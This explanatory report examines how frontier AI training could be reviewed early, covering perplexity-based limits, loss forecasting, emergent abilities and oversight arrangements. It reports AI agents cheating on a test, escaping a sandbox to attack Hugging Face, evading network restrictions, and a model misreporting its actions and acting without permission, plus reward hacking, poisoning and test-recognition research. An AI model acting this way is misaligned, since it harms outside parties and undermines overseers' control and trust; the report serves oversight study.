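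He didn't propose a figure for the first limit or a date. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Reuters noted that he also left open what the milestone would be, how anyone would measure it and who would verify it. These gaps matter because a developer that could decide for itself when monitoring was good enough would hardly be under a limit.

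In OpenAI's statement of 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, gave a broader justification for the idea. OpenAI asks for limits on how far AI's intelligence exceeds people's, even if researchers learn to build perfectly aligned AI, because people might still be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. OpenAI cited pausing some training and evaluation in September as an example of its costly safety decisions. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

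### Comparing scores between companies

A common limit requires scores that are comparable across companies, and ordinary perplexity scores aren't. Perplexity is based on a model's average penalty per token, and the number of tokens in a text depends on the developer's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose two models receive the same total penalty of 1,000 units on the same text. If one company's tokenizer splits the text into 1,000 tokens and the other's splits it into 800, the first model averages 1.00 per token and the second 1.25, although both predicted the text equally well.

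A company could exploit this. Lambert notes in *Perplexity of a probability distribution* that changing the vocabulary size is enough to change the score. Even OpenAI's own series is in some doubt, because the company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for it.

Dividing by the length of the text in bytes solves this particular problem. The usual unit is bits per byte:

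bits per byte = total loss / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

If the text in the example is 4,000 bytes long, both models score 0.36. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, expects companies to need this measure. In the meantime, OpenAI let Microsoft use its test set, and Microsoft reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two figures are comparable because the companies use the same tokenizer. Suleyman called the arrangement a special case.

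A score in bits per byte would still depend on the test text. A company that trains mostly on code will do better on a test made of code, and one that had seen the test set could train on it. OpenAI's test set is also fairly small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly a product of the measurement. Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December, but it used different data and units, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). A government would need a secret test set covering several kinds of text, and access to each company's base model to run it.

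### What a loss limit would miss

The most damaging objection concerns training after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, observes that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which now accounts for a large share of what models can do. He compared OpenAI's figures with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score:

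| OpenAI model | Pretraining log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher on capability. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining losses, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. thezvi also observes that in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, OpenAI's models improved enormously while their pretraining scores hardly changed.

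Pachocki concedes that perplexity misses these gains and doesn't directly correspond to any task people care about. Researchers at Google DeepMind say a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

Pachocki also cautions that nobody knows the lowest achievable loss, or floor. Some of any text is unpredictable, so L can't fall to zero. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38% of the loss above the floor if the floor were 0.60, but only 13% if it were 0.30. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in the score to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor, which would make evenly spaced limits increasingly dangerous.

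Developers could also satisfy the limit without slowing down. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which could be extremely capable but would pass because it predicts ordinary text badly. Kaplan worries about a less contrived response, in which companies that can't improve pretraining put more effort into reinforcement learning. If the training tasks are flawed, a model can learn to pursue high scores or pick up aims nobody intended, so the limit might make models less safe.

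Even so, Larsen and colleagues think a temporary freeze on lower perplexity would be better than nothing, though worse than other ways of slowing development. They find it harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because it involves a definite number. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural basis for limits and urged other companies to publish theirs. Kaplan would rather combine several measures:

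- benchmarks of the finished model, after all its training
- direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring
- records of how much AI is speeding up AI research
- outside auditors based inside the companies
- a delay before a company uses a new model internally to build the next one

Several of these, particularly the benchmarks, have the testing problems described earlier, but they would at least reflect the difference between GPT-4o and o3.

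### A scale trigger that adjusts for efficiency

A perplexity limit works more like a compute threshold than a capability threshold, even though testers have to run a model to measure its perplexity. This is because a developer can predict the score before training, and the score doesn't measure any particular danger. Later training that uses little compute can also make a model much more capable without triggering a perplexity limit or a compute threshold.

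Unlike a compute limit, a loss limit wouldn't have to be lowered repeatedly as pretraining became more efficient. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, and many with far less. If those totals include all the training that California counts, most of these models fall below the state's compute threshold for a frontier model.

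A regulator that limits loss instead of compute can no longer check compliance from outside the company, because chips, electricity bills and cloud records give some evidence of compute but none of loss. The developer sees its loss throughout pretraining, so it could stop a run at the limit, and an inspector with access to the checkpoints could confirm that it had.

OpenAI proposes to use perplexity as a ceiling, at least until monitoring improves. Perplexity is least suited to that use, because a ceiling would have stopped a weaker model and let a stronger one through. Using it as a filter would do less harm, since a model that crossed the threshold would only face closer testing, and a separate test after reinforcement learning could catch models like o3.

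## What can a reviewer learn before and during training?

An early-stage reviewer needs evidence that is available before the large training run starts. By then, the reviewer can find many faults in a project's purpose and data, and can learn roughly how well the model will predict text, because a developer can forecast its loss. Particular dangerous skills are much harder to foresee, and nobody can forecast the model's score on a hacking test.

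### The plan and the data

A written plan should state the project's purpose, data sources, compute and training method. A reviewer can use the purpose and data sources to identify a project that would be dangerous at any size, such as a small tool for designing toxic molecules. The reviewer can work out the compute from the planned numbers of parameters and tokens. If the developer plans to train on another model's output, the reviewer can ask how that model behaved in tests.

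The plan can't show what the model will learn, and the developer may not stick to it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving outside auditors access to a company's training processes, staff and compute allocation records. It also recommends that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. On that principle, approval of a plan might lapse if the developer added a new dataset or doubled the amount of reinforcement learning.

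Before pretraining, a reviewer can inspect the data for known abuse images, repeated personal details and documents about dangerous biology, while the developer can still easily remove them. This works for material that someone can describe in advance, but it would probably miss 250 poisoned documents or a trait hidden in lists of numbers. Reading a dataset also doesn't show how much a model will gain from it, which someone can only find out by training a model.

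### Forecasting loss from pilot runs

Developers can train a series of small models and fit a curve to their losses:

L = E + A × C^(−α)

L is the loss, C is the training compute, and E is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. The constant A sets the size of the remaining loss, and the constant α sets how quickly it shrinks as compute increases. The formula assumes that the developer divides compute sensibly between parameters and tokens.

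Suppose E is 1.7, and two pilots reach a loss of 2.7 at 10^21 FLOP and 2.2 at 10^23. The part of the loss above E falls from 1.0 to 0.5, so a hundredfold increase in compute halves it. (This makes α ln 2 / ln 100, or about 0.15.) Another hundredfold increase should halve it again, to 0.25, giving a predicted loss of 1.95 at 10^25 FLOP.

In practice the developer doesn't know E and has to estimate it from the pilots. The same two results are consistent with other values:

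| Assumed E | Forecast at 10^25 FLOP | Forecast at 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.91 | 1.74 |
| 1.7 | 1.95 | 1.83 |
| 1.9 | 2.01 | 1.94 |

All three curves fit both pilot results exactly. At 10^22 FLOP they differ by less than 0.03, so a third pilot there would distinguish them only if its result were very precise. The gap at 10^25 FLOP is also small, but it corresponds to a large difference in compute, since getting from 1.95 down to 1.91 on the middle curve would take more than three times as much.

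Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found this problem in real training runs. Their forecasts agreed well near the sizes they had trained but diverged for larger models because the estimates of E varied so much. But they found that the formula holds for models with as few as 4 million parameters if researchers tune settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. They could fit a reliable curve when they tried 256 combinations of settings per size, but not when they tried 4 or 16. With 256, a curve fitted to models of up to 34 million parameters also worked for one of 268 million.

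A reviewer should therefore ask how many settings the developer tried, and should distrust a forecast based on a few untuned pilots. Tuning models this small takes relatively little compute. Lourie and colleagues estimate that one run of a 1-billion-parameter model uses as much compute as about 65,000 runs of a 4-million-parameter model.

A careful developer can forecast a large model's loss from much smaller models. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an accurate prediction of GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the run began and used no partial results from it. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, as Belfield estimates, the largest of the smaller models took about 2 × 10^21, a fiftieth of the EU's indicator for general-purpose models. The models that gave the earliest evidence about GPT-4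 would therefore have been far too small to trigger a compute threshold themselves.

### GPT-4's coding score

OpenAI also forecast how well GPT-4 would write short computer programs, this time from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. The test was HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and the measure was the pass rate, the share of attempts that solve a problem. OpenAI fitted this formula:

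−(average of ln(pass rate)) = a × C^(−k)

Here a and k are positive constants, and the average is over a group of problems. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. It recorded its forecasts before training finished. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for the others, except the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than expected.

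The method requires every model to solve each problem at least once, because the logarithm of zero is undefined and very low pass rates are hard to measure. It therefore works best for skills that small models already have to some degree. This is a serious limitation for safety, because reviewers are often most worried about skills that small models lack. If no small model can carry out a certain attack, every pilot scores zero, whether or not the full-size model will succeed.

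A trend among smaller models can also reverse in a larger one. The report cites Hindsight Neglect, a task in which a model must judge whether a bet was sensible, regardless of how it turned out. OpenAI's earlier models got worse at this as they got larger, but GPT-4 did very well.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and collects dozens of examples. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10^23 FLOP for the same jump, so even a known ability has no fixed compute threshold.

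In another task, a model has to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. Google's PaLM, trained with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, later succeeded without the major design changes they had proposed. A reviewer in 2020 could easily have accepted the design explanation and concluded that larger models of this type would not learn the task either.

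Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises the argument: if a model's chance of getting each part right improves smoothly, an all-or-nothing score can still leap. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p. The chance of a perfect answer is p^10:

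| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

Someone who records only perfect answers will see almost no improvement until late. Similarly, Wei and colleagues had noticed that on six of their tasks, loss improved even in small models whose scores were still near chance. But this didn't let them predict when the scores would start to rise.

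By November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) had concluded that the choice of measure explains some sudden jumps in ability but not all of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested saved checkpoints on two sets of exam questions, measuring both the number of right answers and the probability the model gave to the right answer. Both measures improved abruptly once pretraining loss fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that when models' training differed only in the random numbers used, their scores on an addition task fell into two separate clusters, even on a continuous measure. A developer who runs one pilot could get a result from either cluster.

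An all-or-nothing score is often the relevant one for a reviewer. A cyberattack that needs ten correct steps fails if any one goes wrong, so the danger can appear suddenly even if the model improves smoothly at each step. Measuring the steps separately can give some warning, but only of dangers someone has already thought of.

### How reliably task scores can be extrapolated

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier project. Performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the others it got worse, rose and fell, jumped, showed no trend or was too noisy to extrapolate. Some of these differences depended on the set-up. One common-sense test gave an irregular trend in one project and a clean one in another, which used a different number of answer choices and differed in other details.

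Scores on multiple-choice tests are particularly hard to predict from training compute, because the steps used to calculate them weaken their relationship with compute. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five families of models and measured how closely the score on each question followed compute. On one set of science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When they compared the right answer's probability with those of the wrong options, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high. Scoring each answer as simply right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

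To forecast a model's score on a multiple-choice test, a developer has to forecast the probabilities it will give the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the most tempting wrong answer 1%, while a larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The right answer's probability has doubled, but the larger model chooses the wrong answer where the small one chose correctly.

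Newer methods do better on average. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) presents a program, trained on public checkpoints, that forecasts a model's scores from its scores so far and its losses on individual tokens, without assuming a particular curve. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve. A reviewer could use such a program partway through training, once several checkpoints are available. But a low average error on ordinary benchmarks is weak evidence that the program can forecast a rare and dangerous skill, and one large error there would matter more than many accurate forecasts on other tasks.

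Forecasts also depend on keeping the training data the same. Lourie and colleagues' 2026 work relies on earlier evidence that models with equal loss have equal abilities if they learned from the same data, even when their size and design differ. This relationship no longer holds when the data changes. In the 2025 analysis, the ranking of two training datasets for a question-answering task changed depending on whether the researchers measured loss on web text or on computer code.

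*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes how developers use small models to rank possible training datasets. A reviewer whose main worry is the data could ask for similar trials with and without hazardous documents. The trials would have to test for the hazardous knowledge directly, because loss alone could be misleading. If the developer changes the data mixture after the trials, it should repeat them.

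### Checkpoints during pretraining

A checkpoint is the first chance to test the model itself instead of a smaller related model. If scores on a dangerous skill are rising faster than forecast, the developer can stop training before spending the whole budget. A checkpoint can also show whether the loss is following the predicted curve. A large departure would suggest a mistake in the forecast, the data or the training.

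Tests at this stage tend to understate what the finished model will be able to do. Developers usually reduce the learning rate towards the end of a run, which lowers the loss, and a checkpoint saved before then lacks that improvement. It also hasn't learned to follow instructions or use tools. Testers can partly correct for this by copying the checkpoint, finishing the copy with a short round of training and testing the result, though this takes time and compute.

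Schreiber and Goldstein's fine-tuning runs on insecure code give some idea of how often to test. Seven runs of about 40 steps each ended in misalignment, but the misalignment began at very different points. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the last safe checkpoint was at step 8, and in a run that started from the model's base version it was at step 36. Two runs of the same Qwen model, differing only in their random seeds, had their last safe checkpoints at steps 12 and 24. A reviewer who tested once, halfway through, would have missed four of the seven cases. Pretraining may follow a different pattern, but relying on a single checkpoint would be unwise there too.

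### Before and during reinforcement learning

Before reinforcement learning begins, a reviewer can inspect the practice tasks and the programs that score them. A flaw in the scoring can teach a model to cheat. Schreiber and Goldstein cite experiments by Taylor and colleagues in which fine-tuning on harmless examples of cheating the scorer led to wider misalignment. The effect was weak or absent in Qwen models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, so a pilot with models of that size might not have revealed it.

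During reinforcement learning, reviewers can read samples of the model's attempts and look for cheating that the scoring program rewarded. They also need to repeat the capability tests, including at checkpoints within a long run. Given how far o1 outscored GPT-4o, finding no worrying capabilities before reinforcement learning is weak evidence that the model will lack them afterwards.

Once training is complete, testers can examine the model with the tools and computing time it will have in use. This gives the best evidence about skills and behaviour, though it has all the weaknesses of capability testing. Testing before internal use is still early enough to prevent harm. Brundage and colleagues include internal use in their proposed audits because a model can do harm without reaching a customer.

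### Findings that carry over from small models to large ones

Pilots would be much more useful if a safety problem found in a small model reliably appeared in a large one, and if a problem absent from the small model were just as reliably absent from the large one. The evidence for the first condition is stronger than for the second.

Some findings from small models have also held for larger ones, at least within the range researchers tested. The number of poisoned documents needed to plant a simple backdoor hardly changed with model size, and training on bad medical advice misaligned both small and large models. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) compared a full-size model with its "mini" and "nano" versions. In all three, harmful fine-tuning sharply increased harmful answers, and further training partly or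 fully reversed the increase, though larger models seemed more susceptible to the harmful fine-tuning.

Training on insecure code is a clear case where results from smaller models don't transfer to larger ones. It consistently misaligned only very large models, so a developer could have run a careful pilot with a 30-billion-parameter model and found little or nothing.

Small models can also look worse than large ones. *AM-Bench* (2026) measures harmful behaviour by AI agents in simulated scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 misbehaved in 12.5% of cases, its mini version in 14.3% and its nano version in 18.5%. The three are finished products whose training may differ in other ways, so size may not be the whole explanation. *aiXamine* (2026) concludes that post-training affects a model's safety more than size alone, but that a model may need to reach a minimum size before it can learn complex safe behaviour.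 If so, testing a safety method on a very small model could lead a developer to reject something that would work at full size. Wei and colleagues give a precedent: one method of teaching models to follow instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse, and helped only at around 68 billion. (Other researchers soon got a similar method to work in smaller models of a different design.)

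Researchers also disagree about how a model's ability to recognise tests changes with size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) looked in 15 models, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, for internal signals that distinguish tests from ordinary use. The signals grew stronger with size along a smooth curve, and the paper proposed using this curve to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models. The main analysis excluded Qwen models, partly because they might have seen the test material in training.

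Two model families outside that main analysis didn't follow the curve. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5 and three of Google's Gemma 2. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, the signal's strength in Qwen 2.5 rose from 0.71 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.79 at 3 billion, fell to 0.69 at 7 billion and then partly recovered. In Gemma 2 it fell steadily, from 0.76 at 2 billion to 0.59 at 27 billion. Manek found no sign that simple memorisation explained the results.

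Models' answers to direct questions were a poor guide to these signals. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had the strongest signal in its family but guessed slightly worse than chance when Manek asked it which texts were tests. All of these models are small by current standards, so the results don't establish how a frontier model behaves. But they show that a trend fitted across several model families may not hold in another.

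If a small pilot model shows a problem, the developer has good reason to look for it in the large model, and perhaps to fix the training data before training that model. A clean pilot result is a weak reason to skip later tests, particularly for problems that depend on abilities the small model lacks. The developer can strengthen the evidence by running pilots at several sizes and checking whether the problem grows, shrinks or changes erratically with model size.

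The table gives the earliest stage at which a reviewer would have a reasonable chance of finding each type of problem. These stages are judgements based on the available experiments, and a reviewer could find any of the problems later if the developer conceals information.

| Problem | Earliest useful stage | What a reviewer could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous purpose or data source | Written plan | A purpose the developer doesn't disclose |
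| Traits inherited from another model's output | Written plan, if it names that model | Faults nobody has found in the other model |
| Known abuse images, private details or hazardous documents | Data inspection | Material nobody has catalogued or thought to look for |
| Poisoned documents | Data inspection, with luck | Most small attacks, since later tests need the right code phrase |
| High general ability | Pilot runs | Gains from reinforcement learning and tools |
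| Misalignment caused by fine-tuning data | Pilot runs for some data, otherwise checkpoints during fine-tuning | Effects that appear only in very large models |
| A particular dangerous skill | Pretraining checkpoints, but often only after reinforcement learning | Skills nobody tests for |
| Cheating on training tasks | Inspection of the tasks before reinforcement learning | Flaws that the model finds and the reviewer doesn't |
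| Different behaviour during tests | Finished model, before internal use | A model that recognises the tests and gives no sign of it |

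## Who could carry out an early review, and with what powers?

A reviewer who finds a fault in a training plan can do little about it without access to the project and the power to delay it. Governments give reviewers such powers over new drugs and nuclear reactors, and weaker ones over dangerous biological research. AI companies have begun to review their own training runs, but neither the EU nor the US has the power to block a run before it starts.

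### Precedents in biology, medicine and nuclear power

In the US, federal funders review some experiments on dangerous pathogens before they begin. Under a 2024 policy, whether a proposal needs review depends on both the pathogen and the result the researcher can reasonably expect, such as a virus that spreads more easily. The researcher assesses the proposal first, a university committee checks that assessment, and the funding agency decides whether to fund the work and on what conditions. The riskiest proposals go to a panel at the agency's parent department.

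This system relies on researchers to recognise when their own work qualifies. Under an earlier version, the health department's panel considered only a handful of projects in several years, and federal auditors found in 2023 that the standard for referring a project was too vague. In 2022 a Boston University team, with approval from local biosafety reviewers, combined parts of two Covid-19 variants. Officials at the federal institute that had funded some of the laboratory's work said nobody had told them about the experiment. Research without federal money mostly falls outside the system.

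On 5 May 2025, a day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until officials had written a new policy. The term roughly means work that makes a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. Officials missed their 120-day deadline, so funding agencies had to choose which projects to suspend before the detailed rules existed. An AI regulator would have the same problem if its government announced a pause before defining which work it covered.

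Drug trials have a firmer timetable. Before a company first gives a new drug to people in the US, it must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its laboratory and animal results, manufacturing details and trial plan. The FDA has 30 days to object. If it doesn't, the trial can start once an ethics board has approved it. The company usually tests the drug on a few dozen people, then hundreds, then often thousands, and the FDA can halt the trials at any stage.

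Even so, early results can mislead. In London in 2006, six volunteers suffered organ failure after taking TGN1412, an experimental antibody, at 1/500 of the dose that had seemed safe in animals. British regulators had approved the trial. Trials can also be too small to reveal a rare harm. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in the US in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Pilot runs of AI models can likewise give results that don't hold for the full model, and they can be too small to reveal rare harms.

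Under the traditional American system for nuclear power, a company needs one licence to build a reactor and another to run it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission examines the site and a preliminary safety analysis for the first licence, and the final design and operating plans for the second. An independent committee of experts advises the Commission, and the public can take part in hearings.

In two-step nuclear licensing, the regulator decides whether a plant may operate after the company has spent most of the money. At Shoreham, on Long Island, a utility spent about $6 billion on a plant that never operated commercially, largely because state and local authorities wouldn't support an evacuation plan. In 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission introduced a combined licence, which settles most questions before construction. This suggests that an AI regulator should settle what it can before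 the expensive training run and reopen those questions only when there is new evidence.

Stanford University has tried a lighter form of review for AI research, called the Ethics and Society Review. Researchers applying to participating grant programmes can't receive the money until they complete it. They describe their project's risks to society and how they will reduce them, and a panel of faculty from several fields may ask for changes. In 2021, Michael Bernstein and colleagues evaluated the first year, in which the panel reviewed 41 proposals. Of the researchers they surveyed, 58% felt that the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to use it again.

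The panel has to rely heavily on what researchers tell it, and it loses most of its leverage once the university has paid out the grant. A large AI company doesn't need a grant, so a review of its projects would need some other leverage over the company, such as a legal duty or control of its access to computing power.

### What the EU requires before release

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the AI Act's compute threshold for systemic risk. Providers plan their compute in advance, so the notice may be due before pretraining starts. But the provider doesn't have to wait for an answer before it starts training.

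The Code of Practice, from July 2025, covers more of a model's life. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Signatories must finish a written safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission. During development they run lighter tests at points they set in advance, for example by date, training compute or stage of work. They promise to continue only if they themselves judge the risks acceptable, and to send the Commission's AI Office a full report by the time of release. The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model on the market, but it has no power to approve a training run.

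A model that a company keeps for its own research may fall largely outside the Act. The law exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. One of its recitals adds that a company's duties shouldn't cover a model of its own that it uses for purely internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A model that does AI research and never reaches a customer seems to fit that description.

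A regulator could reply that the model is essential to a product if it writes much of the code for the company's next commercial model. The Commission's guidelines also treat a model's lifecycle as beginning with the large pretraining run. But until the Commission or a court settles the question, a company has a plausible reason to tell the regulator little about some of its strongest models.

### OpenAI's pauses

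In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test looked for answers online and for clues to the grading instead of just solving the problems. They escaped their sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet, and attacked Hugging Face. MacCarthy and Beier point out in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (2026) that the public had no access to the models involved, so the failure lay in how the company ran its experiments. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint couldn't have caught a problem that arose much earlier.

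OpenAI announced in August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In September, an agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and asked a public chatbot a question, and OpenAI then paused training on its most capable models.

OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, reports that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and sometimes proceeded with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hoped to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning. That makes sense if the faults arose in post-training, but it means that cancelling the release did not stop the development work.

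### Safety cases for training

On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines for making a safety case before reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three parts. The first, alignment training, is meant to avoid rewarding a model for cheating. People and AI agents check the training tasks, and the scoring programs penalise attempts to exploit them. Developers also track how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds at which further work is blocked.

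The second part is containment. After a safety analysis of the attempt itself, developers use checkpoints from large training runs to attack the sandbox and look for gaps. The third part is live monitoring, with alerts that can call a member of staff and pause a run automatically. OpenAI also recommends storing records of the agents' actions where nobody can alter them, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

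These guidelines give a reviewer something specific to inspect, but they don't cover pretraining or the use of a finished model. OpenAI also calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", because AI models behave less predictably than aircraft or power stations. In November, the company described a wider process in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it reaches outsiders. OpenAI now thinks frontier training should have no live internet access. But its own staff carry out the reviews, and the company says only that its Safety Advisory Group may check them.

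### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic postponed a pretraining run before it had begun, moving it from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the explanation by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive: the company had decided that its next generation of models required better alignment and security than it had at the time. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

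Anthropic in effect carried out an early-stage review of itself when it delayed pretraining its next model. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that small-scale research continued during the delay. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. It also began requiring tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and was re-examining its pretraining data and reinforcement-learning tasks.

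Outsiders have little way of checking the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that only Anthropic's own documents show both the original date and the new one, and that Anthropic decides when the work is good enough. In its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, the company had already told investors about a delay of "more than a month". Tech Trenches thinks the delay probably happened, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It also notes that Anthropic kept releasing new products.

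OpenAI paused training after an attack and a gap in its network controls, and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was less honest and acted without permission. Anthropic acted on its own judgement that its protections weren't ready. No compute figure triggered any of these pauses. A regulator might have used a compute threshold to decide which companies to watch, but not to decide when they should stop.

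### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company for an extended period, rather than only testing a model just before release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) promised in September to give them long-term access similar to an employee's, so they could check safety practices, report incidents and help assess training processes as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

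The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* carries a Reuters report that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential details, not approve whole reports. The disagreement is hard to resolve because information a company considers secret may be what a reader needs to judge the risk.

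Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, but can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can criticise in public without revealing what was redacted. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish.

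On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Transluce has access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Apollo will spend four months inside the company, but OpenAI chooses which staff it can interview and may withhold information for security or intellectual property reasons.

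Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of groups but says the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

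Both programmes are voluntary, and both companies choose their evaluators. METR's terms at Anthropic come fairly close to what an early review needs, since the team can see work in progress and publish what it finds, although it can't stop a training run.

### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November Amodei proposed that the law should supply this missing power. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for legislation on companies at or near the frontier. In Mynavi News' account, they are:

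1. Companies must assess risks when they start training a new frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They must also disclose serious incidents.
2. A government body, or third parties it has approved, must test and audit the models. Where the risk is unacceptable, the authorities can block release, training or internal use through a defined procedure.
3. Independent evaluators must have access close to an employee's.
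4. A company must wait about 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The responsible agency can extend the wait.
5. Models that reach set levels of capability must meet matching standards of safety and security, or the authorities can block their training or use.

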